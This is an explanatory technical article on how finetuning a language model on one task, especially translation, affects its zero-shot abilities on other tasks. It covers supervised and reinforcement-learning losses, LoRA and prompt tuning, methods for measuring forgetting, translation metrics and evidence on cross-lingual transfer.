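# How finetuning on one task affects a language model's zero-shot ability on other tasks

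## What does finetuning change in a language model?

Finetuning means training an existing language model further on data for one task, such as translating English into German. It usually makes the model better at that task, but it can also make the model worse at things it did well before, sometimes including tasks that seem very similar to the new one.

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The base model is the model before the finetuning in question, and the finetuned model is compared with it. The base model may have come straight from pretraining, or its developers may already have trained it to follow instructions.

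### Pretraining and prompting

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on very large amounts of general text. The objective is to predict each token from the ones before it. The model's probability for a text of n tokens is a product of such predictions,

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

and training adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to make this product larger for the texts in the corpus. The largest current models have more than a trillion weights, and developers pretrain them on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an AI company's account of its finetuning experiments.

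Language models learn tasks such as translation and summarization from unlabeled text, because the web is full of examples of people doing them. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, prints some examples from the model's training text. In one, a news item quotes a politician in French and then gives the English after the words "which translates as". A model that understands some of the French will predict the English better. GPT-2 learned a little translation this way. It scored 11.5 BLEU from French into English and 5 in the other direction. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human one. These scores are poor, and 5 is slightly worse than word-by-word substitution using a bilingual word list. But the researchers had deliberately filtered out non-English pages, leaving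 only about 10 megabytes of French.

Later researchers counted the accidental translations in pretraining text and tested the effect of removing them. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) counted over 30 million translation pairs across at least 44 languages in the pretraining text of PaLM, a Google model. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1.35 billion weights from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish. They trained some models on ordinary web text and others on the same text without the roughly 2% of documents that mixed two languages. Removing those documents lowered average translation quality from 22.3 BLEU to 9.8, while scores on understanding and reasoning tasks changed by at most 4%. Putting back only the documents that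 contained real translations (thesis abstracts in two languages, dictionary pages, Airbnb listings) raised the average to 20.2.

Placing the translation next to the original also matters. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) pretrained two 1.1-billion-parameter models on the same English, Indonesian and Chinese sentences. For one model they placed each sentence beside its translation, and for the other they shuffled the English sentences to separate them from their translations. The first model scored 21.95 BLEU from English into Indonesian, and the second scored 1.98. They ran each experiment only once, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. The next-token objective would also lead us to expect it, because a translation helps with prediction only if it is in the model's context.

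Newer models may have been explicitly trained to translate during pretraining. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) describes pretraining that deliberately joins each document to its translation in a single training sequence, now that machine translation can produce translated documents in bulk.

Users give a pretrained model a task by writing a prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) established the terms for two kinds of prompt in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on GPT-3. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only an instruction, such as to translate a given English sentence into French. In a few-shot test, it also contains some worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments. Neither test changes the model's weights, but the same model can get very different scores on the two. When Qorib and colleagues tested the 1.1-billion-weight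 version of BLOOM, an openly available multilingual model, on translation from English into Indonesian, it scored 2.19 BLEU with no examples and 21.92 with five. The model already had the ability, but the instruction alone mostly failed to bring it out. A low zero-shot score is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do a task.

Translation researchers also use "zero-shot" to describe a language pair that was absent from the finetuning data. A test can be zero-shot in both senses. For example, in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) finetuned models on English–German translation, then tested them on translating French, Chinese, Hindi, Turkish and Polish into German with no examples in the prompt.

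### The supervised loss

Supervised finetuning, or SFT, needs a dataset of inputs x and target answers y. For translation, x might be an English sentence with an instruction and y its German translation. Training lowers the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P(y_t \mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here y_t is the t-th token of the target and y_{<t} stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the target is "Guten Morgen" and each word is one token. If the model assigns "Guten" a probability of 0.5 and "Morgen" a probability of 0.8 after "Guten", the loss for this example is −log 0.5 − log 0.8, or about 0.92 with natural logarithms. Raising either probability lowers the loss, which is zero when both probabilities are 1.

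The finetuning objective is nearly the same as the pretraining objective. Zhang and colleagues join input and target into one sequence, as in pretraining, but compute the log-likelihood on the target alone. Radford and colleagues had already noted that the supervised objective is the unsupervised one evaluated on part of the sequence. So finetuning continues the same kind of learning on a much smaller and narrower set of texts.

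The finetuning loss is summed only over the finetuning dataset. If that dataset consists of German sentences, the loss has no term for Polish, arithmetic or summarising, so training updates the weights to lower the loss on German regardless of the effect on the model's other abilities. An update might leave those abilities unchanged or even improve them, but nothing in plain supervised finetuning prevents it from damaging them.

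### Full finetuning, LoRA and prompt tuning

The loss does not determine which weights training may change. Full finetuning changes all of them, from Φ₀ in the base model to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ has as many entries as Φ₀. Finetuning a 175-billion-weight model for ten tasks this way means storing ten models of 175 billion weights each.

That cost was the main motive for parameter-efficient finetuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The most popular version is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves such a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

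$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The user picks the rank r, which is usually far smaller than m or n. Implementations also multiply BA by a constant scaling factor. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model at the first step of training. Training then changes only A and B.

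In the smallest model that Zhang and colleagues used, which has about a billion weights, the feed-forward layers have matrices of 2048 by 8192. Full finetuning trains all 2048 × 8192 = 16,777,216 numbers in such a matrix. With LoRA at rank 4, B holds 2048 × 4 = 8,192 numbers and A holds 4 × 8192 = 32,768, for a total of 40,960, about one four-hundredth as many. This restricts how training can change the matrix. BA is the same size as W and all its entries can be nonzero, but its columns must all be weighted sums of the same four columns of B. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a task needs only a simple change like this.

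Experiments that use LoRA may differ a good deal in which layers they adapt and what rank they use. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the feed-forward layers, and Thinking Machines varied the rank from 1 to 512.

Prompt tuning changes none of the model's matrices. Before a model processes a text, it looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, which gives a stack of vectors X. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a short stack of trainable vectors P in front of X and fed the combination [P; X] to a frozen model. Training uses the same loss as before but changes only P. P works like a prompt, except that its vectors need not match any word in the vocabulary, and Lester and colleagues mostly could not interpret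 the ones they trained. For the largest T5 model from Google, which has 11 billion weights, a prompt of five vectors contains only 20,480 numbers. In the billion-weight model of Zhang and colleagues, a prompt of 100 vectors adds 0.017% to the parameter count, while rank-4 LoRA adds 0.19%.

### Training on the model's own answers

In supervised finetuning the target answers come from outside. A person or another model wrote them before training began, and they stay fixed. Reinforcement learning has the model being trained produce the answers itself. For each input the model generates several outputs, a scoring rule or another model gives each one a reward, and the update makes the better ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side. For a single input x, they come to:

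$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\log P(y^{*}\mid x)$$

$$L_{\text{RL}}=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} A_i \log P(y_i\mid x)$$

Here y* is the fixed answer from outside, and y_1 to y_k are k answers the model has just generated. A_i (unrelated to LoRA's matrix A) is the advantage of the i-th answer, meaning its reward relative to the other answers to the same input. Suppose the model tries a sum four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. One common method subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each. The right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so the update raises the probability of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong ones. The supervised loss never directly lowers the probability of a bad answer. It can also train the model on a target it would almost never have written, whereas reinforcement learning can only use answers the model already produces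 occasionally. Researchers call training on the current model's own outputs "on-policy".

The choice of loss is separate from the choice of which weights to update. Thinking Machines, for example, ran reinforcement learning with both LoRA and full finetuning. Comparing "LoRA" with "reinforcement learning" would therefore mix up the two choices.

### Specialisation, forgetting and failure to learn

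Specialisation is the narrowing of a model's behaviour towards the task it was finetuned on. In 2020, Brown and colleagues raised the concern that developers build large models to absorb a great deal in pretraining but then finetune them on very narrow data, which the models can fit too closely to perform well on anything else. Forgetting is a measured drop in performance, after finetuning, on something the base model could do. A model may specialise without measurable forgetting. For example, a model finetuned to write German might answer vague prompts in German but still write a good English summary when the instruction is clear.

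A bad score after finetuning can also mean that the model never had the skill. When Lester and colleagues used prompt tuning, several mid-sized T5 models with the original pretraining never learned to output a valid label on many tasks. They copied parts of the input or returned nothing, and scored 0%. Those scores reflect a failure to learn the new task and don't measure ability on the old ones. The model may also have lacked an ability before finetuning. One of Qorib and colleagues' models, pretrained on mostly English text with no translations deliberately added, scored only 0.80 BLEU from English into Chinese. If someone finetuned that model to classify film reviews and then found that it could not translate into Chinese, it would not have forgotten anything. Distinguishing these cases from forgetting requires the base model's score on the same test with the same prompt.

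LoRA and prompt tuning leave the original weights unchanged, so removing what they added restores the base model exactly, including any ability lost in finetuning. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, gives one command that disables every adapter (the added matrices) for base-model use and another that turns them back on. Hu and colleagues point out that even after someone has merged BA into W to save computation, subtracting it recovers W. After full finetuning, the base model can be recovered only if somebody kept a copy of the old weights. But people use a finetuned model with the adapter or learned prompt in place, and its behaviour can change even when W is frozen, because the output of a LoRA model depends on W + BA. Tests for forgetting therefore need to be run with the addition switched on.

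As an invented example of what specialisation can look like, suppose a model is finetuned with LoRA only on English–German sentence pairs. A user gives it this prompt: "Summarise in one short English sentence: The library will close on Friday for repairs to the roof. It will open again on Monday at nine." Before finetuning, the model answered: "The library is closed for roof repairs until Monday." Now it answers: "Die Bibliothek wird am Freitag wegen Reparaturen am Dach geschlossen. Sie öffnet am Montag um neun Uhr wieder." This is an accurate and complete translation, but the user asked for a short English summary. With the adapter switched off, the model gives the English summary again.

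## How is a loss of zero-shot ability measured?

Researchers measure forgetting by giving a model the same tests before and after finetuning. The tests should cover the trained task, related tasks and tasks that have little to do with it. For example, researchers who finetune a model on English–German translation might test it on English–German translation, English–Dutch translation and arithmetic. The English–German score shows whether the finetuning worked, and the other two show how the model's other abilities changed.

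Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, finetuned small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, on 1,024 medical exam questions. They then tested the models on medical questions and on seven older tasks, including school arithmetic and commonsense reasoning. In *InstructReplay* (2026), a study of teaching models new facts, the forgetting score is an average over five benchmarks for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming:

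$$F=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\max(0,\;G_k^0-G_k)$$

Here $G_k^0$ is the score on benchmark k before finetuning and $G_k$ is the score after it. Taking the maximum with zero means that only declines count. If a model loses 4 points on programming, gains 4 on mathematics and stays the same on the rest, its average score is unchanged, but F is 0.8.

### The base model's score

A different finetuned model's score can't replace the base model's score as the baseline for measuring a loss. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (2024) tests Llama-2 on Hausa and Icelandic because neither is among the languages listed for its pretraining corpus, and compares the results with those of a Llama-2 finetuned on English and German. That model is a sensible control for testing whether training on Hausa helps, but it can't be used to measure what ability was lost through the German training, because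 it had that training too.

*The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation* (2025) reports the base model's score as well as those of its finetuned models. One model, finetuned on translation among six languages, was much less likely than the base model to write in the wrong language when translating among six other languages. Someone who tested only the finetuned model might have blamed finetuning for the remaining wrong-language output.

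The prompt can also create an apparent loss. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of the Qwen2.5 model that had received extra pretraining on code. With zero-shot prompts, these models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, but most of the loss disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples. The models tended to answer a question about US presidents with code, which sometimes contained the answer in a form the scoring software could not find. This is still a real loss of zero-shot ability for someone who types a plain question, but it is different from losing the knowledge itself.

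### Untrained translation directions

Translation gives researchers many related tasks to test, and they differ in what the finetuning data left out. Suppose the data contains only English→German and French→English:

- Polish→German has an unseen source, because Polish is not in the data.
- English→Polish has an unseen target.
- French→German is an unseen pair. Both languages are in the data, but never together.

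*Adapting Multilingual Neural Machine Translation to Unseen Languages* (2019), which predates today's large language models, separates the first two cases and calls an unseen target the more challenging one. With an unseen target, the model has to write the unseen language rather than just understand it. *Eliciting the Translation Ability of Large Language Models via Multilingual Finetuning* (2023) includes a stricter test in which neither language appears in the finetuning data, such as Polish→Czech here. The model must then get its knowledge of both languages from pretraining, and only its knowledge of the task from finetuning.

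In a large experiment, an average over many translation directions can hide losses in some of them. *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation* covers 12 languages, or 132 directions. Six of the languages are in the main finetuning set, so 30 directions are fully trained and another 30 involve no trained language. The other 72, which the paper calls "partially supervised", combine a trained language with an untrained one. Half of those have an unseen source and half have an unseen target, so the group's average could stay fairly high even if translation into the untrained languages got much worse. *How Multilingual Are Large Language Models Fine-Tuned for Translation?* (2024) also uses 132 translation tasks, to test the TOWER family of translation models.

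In this section, an "unseen" language is one missing from the finetuning data, so the model may already know it very well. In the Llama-2 experiments with Hausa and Icelandic, the word instead means a language missing from the listed pretraining data.

### Translation metrics and wrong-language output

BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. COMET is a neural network that takes the source, the translation and usually a human reference translation, and predicts the score a human judge would give. BLEURT is also a neural network trained on human ratings, but it compares the translation only with the reference. A separate language identification program predicts which language a text is in.

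Most translation researchers now prefer COMET and similar metrics to BLEU because they agree better with human judges. But these metrics can penalize off-target output (text in the wrong language) far too little, and this failure matters a great deal after finetuning. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored one system's Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese translations of the same English sentences as if they were all meant to be Russian. They also scored two kinds of worthless output for comparison.

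| Output scored as an English→Russian translation | COMET |
|---|---|
| Correct Russian translation | 0.853 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 |
| Fluent but unrelated Russian sentences | 0.463 |
| Nothing at all | 0.316 |

A model that answered every request for Russian in Ukrainian would lose only 0.056 points. This would look like a slight fall in quality in a results table, but someone who reads Russian and not Ukrainian would have trouble using any of the translations. Even Chinese output scores higher than an unrelated sentence in Russian.

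Zouhar and colleagues recommend running language identification first and giving a score of zero to any output in the wrong language. If a fifth of the translations were in Ukrainian, the average would fall from 0.853 to about 0.68 with this correction, but only to about 0.84 without it. They also advise checking the result with an overlap metric such as BLEU, which gives wrong-language output a score near zero, especially when the script differs. But a low BLEU score could also come from bad Russian, which needs a different fix than good Ukrainian does, so it helps to report the share of output in the wrong language separately.

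The software version can also change the score. Zouhar and colleagues scored the same English→German translations with the same COMET model and got 0.796 with an old version of the package and 0.837 with a new one. That gap is nearly as large as the one between Russian and Ukrainian output. If someone takes the score before finetuning from an older publication and computes the score after finetuning themselves, the version difference alone could create the appearance of forgetting or hide it.

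### Losses hidden by averages

Suppose a base model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. After finetuning, it gets 90 of those 600 wrong but correctly answers 90 others that it used to get wrong. Accuracy is 60% both times, so comparing the averages shows no forgetting, even though the model now gets wrong 15% of the questions it used to get right, or 9% of all the questions.

Harmon and colleagues argue that such gains and losses should not cancel out when a test measures knowledge, because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare the answers question by question. Forgetting is the share of all questions whose answers go from right to wrong, and backward transfer is the share whose answers go from wrong to right. In the example, both are 9%.

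In a multiple-choice test, some of these changes are luck. Suppose each question has four options and the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer. For every three wrong guesses there should be about one lucky right one, so 400 wrong answers imply about 133 lucky ones. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many of the lucky answers will later turn out wrong by multiplying them by the error rate after training:

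$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\times(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

Here a is accuracy and k is the number of options. In the example this is 0.4/3 × 0.4, or 5.3%. Subtracting it from 9% leaves 3.7% of questions forgotten beyond chance. The adjusted gain is also 3.7%.

This correction is rough. If finetuning changed none of the answers the model got right without guessing, and the model guessed again on every other question, three quarters of its 133 lucky answers would turn wrong. That is 100 questions, more than the 90 in the example, so the formula can subtract too little. It can also subtract too much, because a finetuned model may repeat the base model's guess. As a check, Harmon and colleagues ran each test at least three times and counted only changes that showed up consistently in two runs. The overall pattern stayed the same.

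They applied the method to almost 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after some further training, on about 100 sub-benchmarks. They call forgetting below 10% low and forgetting between 10% and 20% moderate. Most of the totals were low or moderate, which is milder than much of the earlier literature on "catastrophic forgetting" would suggest. These are some of them, after the correction for guessing:

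| Model after training | What the training taught | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder Instruct 14B | Following instructions | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Mathematics (continued pretraining) | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning, from a base model | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| s1.1 32B | Reasoning, from a small dataset | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| OpenThinker2 32B | Reasoning, from a large mixed dataset | 2.9% | 5.3% |
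| OpenMath2 8B | Mathematics, from a large dataset | 28.8% | 4.2% |

The first row is a real example of an average that hides a loss, because the gains and losses nearly cancel but fall on different subjects. The model gained 20.3% and lost 3.0% on open-ended mathematics problems. On the "culture" questions, which are about sports and films, it gained 2.8% and lost 16.6%.

Models trained on narrow data, such as only mathematics or only code, generally forgot more than models trained on a mixture, which fits the idea that finetuning damages abilities its data leaves out. But these are finished models from different developers, and they differ in size, starting point and amount of data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of breadth. For the instruction-tuning results, Harmon and colleagues gave the pretrained models a few examples in the prompt, to teach them the answer format, and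 gave the instruction-tuned models none. Some of the changes may therefore come from the prompts.

Next to each result, Harmon and colleagues also print the largest possible loss, which depends on how much the base model knew. After instruction tuning, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 2.5% on open-ended mathematics, where the base model could solve only 8.4% of the problems, and 8.7% on liberal arts, where it could solve 65.3%. It therefore lost about 30% of what it could do in mathematics and 13% of what it could do in liberal arts.

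Cho and colleagues also saw gains and losses nearly cancel out in a controlled experiment. They finetuned the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 on 256 medical questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, for a net gain of 0.05 percentage points. They did not correct for guessing, so some of those changes are probably luck. They also report retention, the share of initially correct answers that stay correct. In the example of 1,000 questions, retention would be 510 out of 600, or 85%.

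### Behaviour beyond factual knowledge

Question-by-question counting still finds only the losses that the questions cover. A test of general knowledge would not notice a translation model that had stopped following requests for a formal tone, for example. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, assembled 28 benchmarks to look for a wider range of changes. They sort them into three groups:

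- what the model can do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning and work in other languages
- what it does by default, such as how long its answers are and when it refuses
- how reliably it carries out instructions, for instance by producing valid JSON, using tools or remembering a constraint from earlier in a conversation

One study finetuned seven instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical data. The usual benchmarks showed no loss in one of them, the 80-billion-weight Qwen model trained on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on a knowledge test and by 0.7% on an instruction-following test, but fell by 16.4% on tasks in other languages.

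Thede and colleagues compared instruction finetuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Instruction finetuning is supervised finetuning on instructions and model answers. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and trains the model to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. With the same amount and mix of data, learning rate and batch size, instruction finetuning lowered scores by 12.66% on average and DPO by about 2.5%. Instruction finetuning damaged much more than the models' knowledge. Llama models lost up to 29.4% on multilingual tasks, and the answers of Gemma models became 39.3% less verbose.

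Whether shorter answers are a loss depends on the user. Thede and colleagues acknowledge this and count such changes as drift that a developer has to judge. The overall average therefore mixes clear failures, such as worse results in other languages, with changes that some users would welcome.

CapTrack found no consistent effect of model size, except that smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly. In the instruction-tuning results of Harmon and colleagues, larger models forgot slightly less. For example, Qwen2.5 forgot 8.5% with 3 billion weights and 6.7% with 32 billion. The two studies use different training data, tests and scales, so they don't directly contradict each other. CapTrack reports changes relative to the starting score, so a fall from 80 to 75 counts as about 6%, and a fall from 20 to 15 as 25%. This should make losses look smaller in large models,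 which usually start higher, but they still showed no general advantage.

### Comparing methods at equal performance

A training method can cause little forgetting simply because it barely changes the model. Harmon and colleagues report their lowest total forgetting, 1.3%, for the reasoning model INTELLECT-2. But the model gained only 1.4% and barely improved on the mathematics it was trained for, and they suspect that training left it largely unchanged. It would therefore be a mistake to recommend its training method as a way to prevent forgetting.

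The same problem affects comparisons between remedies. Cho and colleagues finetuned a model on 256 medical examples. Its medical score rose by 1.17 points, and its largest loss on an unrelated task was 1.56 points. When they replaced 59 of the medical examples with questions from older tasks, answered by the original model, the largest loss shrank to 0.68 points, but the medical gain also shrank, to 0.49. The older questions may have reduced the forgetting, or the model may have forgotten less because it had fewer medical examples to learn from.

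A fair comparison therefore measures how much each method forgets at the same level of performance on the trained task, such as 30 BLEU on English–German translation. This requires training with each method several times, at different learning rates or for different lengths of time, and recording scores on both the trained task and the other tasks. Matching performance is especially important when comparing LoRA with full finetuning, because LoRA often learns less as well as forgetting less.

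Matching the learning rate is no substitute, because it can have a large effect on either score. Cho and colleagues finetuned the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to classify the stance of Chinese texts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the model gained 12.0 points on the new task and kept 97% of its correct answers on unrelated tasks. At 3 × 10⁻⁶ it gained 9.7 points and kept 82%, and at 10⁻⁵ it lost 2.1 points and kept only 33%. A method tested only at the highest rate would look terrible because of the learning rate, not the method itself. Each rate had only two runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a fall from 97% to 33% is too large to be noise.

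*InstructReplay* also subtracts the forgetting score from the learning score, which makes methods easier to rank. Because this gives the two scores equal weight, the paper also reports them separately and checks whether other weightings change its conclusions.

Two finetuning methods can perform similarly on one measure of the trained task and very differently on another. For their main experiments, Thede and colleagues chose learning rates for instruction finetuning and DPO so that the two would perform comparably in the trained field. On a benchmark of legal tasks, the average gain over the seven models was 2.3% for instruction finetuning and 4.3% for DPO, so DPO did not forget less there simply because it learned less law. On a test of cause and effect in medical papers, instruction finetuning improved the 70-billion-weight Llama's score by 34%, while DPO lowered it by 45%. When another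 model judged medical advice, it rated the DPO-trained models better than the originals in 69% to 89% of comparisons, against 9% to 42% for instruction finetuning. DPO had an advantage on that test because it had trained on preferences for this kind of advice.

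## Why is transfer to a related task expected to be easier?

Most researchers would expect finetuning a language model on English→German translation to harm French→German translation less than English→French, because French→German has the same target language as the training data. Zhang and colleagues relied on this expectation when they tested their finetuned models on translation from new languages into the trained target language. The expectation is based on an argument about what translation involves and on a 2016 result from Google's translation system.

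### The parts of a translation task

To translate a sentence, a model has to understand the source, recognise that the task is translation, and write in the target language. Finetuning on English→German trains the model to recognise the task and write German. The only other ability French→German requires is understanding French, which a multilingual base model may already have learned in pretraining.

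For English→French, the model can interpret the English and recognize that it should translate, but it has to write French after thousands of examples in which the correct output was German. Because every output was German, the model can reach a low loss in finetuning without using the target language named in the instruction.

There is good evidence that a model needs very little training to recognise the task. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 needed only 32 sentence pairs, spread over ten translation directions, to match or beat three instruction-tuned models of about its size. Increasing the 32 pairs to 1,024 added 2 COMET points on average (on a scale of 0 to 100), and increasing them to about 75,000 added only 0.5 more. Three or four sentence pairs per direction are too few to teach a model Czech or Japanese, so it must have learned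 the languages before finetuning.

Research on language models' internals also supports splitting translation into parts. *Translation Heads* (2026) examined attention heads, the units that make up a model's attention layers, in Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. Across 20 translation directions, one set of heads handled the choice of output language and a separate set handled the meaning of the sentence, with about 1% of the heads in each set. Steering both sets made the models translate well even when the prompt named neither the task nor the language.

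However, the argument assumes that the model's understanding of French survives the finetuning, which the loss does nothing to ensure. So the argument predicts that French→German will suffer less than English→French, but not that French→German will be as good as it was in the base model.

### Google's multilingual translation system

*Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) is the usual citation for easier transfer. At the time, a translation system normally handled one language pair, so a service with 100 languages could in theory need about 10,000 models. Johnson and colleagues trained a single network on many pairs at once. Their only change was to begin each source sentence with a marker for the target language, such as Spanish. The input had no marker for the source language, so the network had to infer it.

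The network's encoder turned the source sentence into vectors, and its decoder produced the translation from them. All the languages shared the encoder, the decoder and one vocabulary of word pieces, so the network could be asked to translate between a language pair that wasn't in the training data. Johnson and colleagues trained one model on Portuguese→English and English→Spanish, and another on both directions of both pairs, then had each translate Portuguese→Spanish.

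| System | Portuguese→Spanish data in training | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on two directions | None | 21.62 |
| Model trained on four directions | None | 24.75 |
| Two separate models, translating through English | None | 30.91 |
| Model trained only on Portuguese→Spanish | All available | 31.50 |
| Four-direction model with some extra training | About a tenth as much | 31.77 |

The researchers had expected the method not to work at all, but the zero-shot translations were usable, though 6 to 9 points worse than translating twice through English. In the last row, adding a small amount of Portuguese→Spanish data closed the whole gap, so the model must already have learned most of what it needed for that translation.

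The results were worse for less similar languages. A larger model trained on 12 directions scored 9.14 when translating zero-shot from Spanish into Japanese, and 18.00 when translating through English. Zero-shot translation could also be poor between closely related languages. A model trained on English paired with Russian, Belarusian and Ukrainian scored 16.73 from Ukrainian into Russian, while a model that had also trained on pairs between Russian and the other two languages scored 30.53.

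### Evidence for shared representations

Johnson and colleagues suspected that the network was learning a form of interlingua, a common representation of meaning that doesn't depend on the language. To look for one, they took 74 sentences available in English, Japanese and Korean and had a model translate each version into the other two languages. They recorded the vector that the decoder received from the encoder at each step, then projected the resulting 9,978 vectors so that they could be plotted. The vectors clustered by meaning. One cluster, for example, held the vectors from translating a sentence about the height of the stratosphere from all three source languages.

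Another test blended the markers for two target languages, Japanese and Korean, in varying proportions. The model usually switched from one language to the other at around equal weights instead of mixing them. This fits the idea that the meaning and the output language are separate choices.

However, the model trained only on Portuguese→English and English→Spanish had only a partly shared representation. Many of its zero-shot Portuguese→Spanish translations formed a separate cluster from the trained directions, and these translations tended to be bad. The further a zero-shot translation lay from a trained translation of the same sentence, the lower its BLEU score tended to be, with a correlation of −0.42.

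Later research supports this. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (Stap, 2025) found that languages gain more from multilingual training when the model represents them similarly. Adding a training term that pulled the representations together improved translation for languages with little data, so the link is more than a correlation. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) measured how much each attention head in the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Aya affects the probability of the right translation, and found that the most important heads were largely the same across language pairs.

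How many concepts a model shares across languages depends on its pretraining. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found almost no concepts common to English and Mandarin in GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English text, but found more in multilingual Llama and Qwen models. Even bilingual training doesn't make concepts fully language-neutral. In *Double Trouble* (2026), models trained on English and another language represented English concepts differently from English-only models, and this difference was larger than that between English-only models trained with different random seeds.

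### Does the 2016 result apply to finetuning?

Johnson and colleagues state that their method works only between languages that the model has already seen in training, one as a source and the other as a target, and "not for entirely new ones". Later citations tend to leave out this limit. Their model had been trained on many examples with Portuguese as the source and many with Spanish as the target, so only the combination was new. In contrast, when a language model is finetuned on English→German and tested on French→German, French never appears as a source in the finetuning data, so the model's knowledge of French has to come from pretraining.

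The 2016 system also started from random weights and trained on a mix of all its language pairs throughout, which Johnson and colleagues note is a simple way to prevent forgetting. A finetuned model learns its languages first and then trains on a narrow task without returning to its earlier training data, so it can forget some of what it learned. The 2016 experiments can't show how much it will retain.

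*Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer of Neural Machine Translation with Multilingual Pretrained Encoders* (2021) distinguishes its problem from Johnson's. The model trains on one language pair and then translates from other languages into the same target language. It relies on a pretrained encoder to handle the languages missing from the translation data.

The closest direct test is in *Multilingual Denoising Pre-training for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), the paper on mBART. Its researchers pretrained an encoder–decoder model on ordinary text in 25 languages, with no translation pairs. They then finetuned it on one language into English and tested it on eleven others into English. Some of the results were remarkably good:

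- After finetuning on Italian, it scored 34.1 BLEU from Dutch. Finetuning on Dutch itself gave 43.3.
- After finetuning on Korean, it scored 32.3 from Dutch.
- After finetuning on Hindi, it scored 17.9 from Nepali, which beat the 14.5 from finetuning on Nepali.
- From Chinese, the best transferred score was only 9.2, against 23.7 from finetuning on Chinese.

The same procedure without pretraining always gave about 0 BLEU. So pretraining can replace Johnson's joint training as the way a model learns to understand a new source language. The Korean result is probably due in part to subject matter, since the Korean and Dutch data both came from TED talks. *Towards Making the Most of Cross-Lingual Transfer for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea by training a model to translate six languages into English, after which it could translate from 100.

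These experiments confirm that training on one source language can help with others. They provide little evidence about forgetting, because mBART had no translation ability to lose before finetuning. A modern language model can often translate from French into German before anyone finetunes it, so finetuning it on another source language could improve or worsen that ability.

### How training on English pairs can harm other pairs

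The main counterargument comes from *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which trained systems like Johnson's to translate between English and several other languages, but not between those other languages. In this data, German sentences are always translated into English. The model can therefore predict the output language from either the marker that names the target or the language of the source. Both are always right for German input, so the training loss doesn't favor the marker. If the model comes to rely on the source language, it will translate German into English even when the marker names French.

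Gu and colleagues describe the problem with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(i;z)=\sum_{i,z}p(i,z)\,\log_2\frac{p(i,z)}{p(i)\,p(z)}$$

Here i is the source language and z is the language of the output. Suppose the training data has equal amounts of all six directions between English and German, Spanish and French. Then I(i; z) is exactly 1 bit, because knowing the source language settles whether the output is English. If the data had all twelve directions among the four languages, it would be only 0.42 bits. (It would not be zero, because nobody translates a sentence into its own language.)

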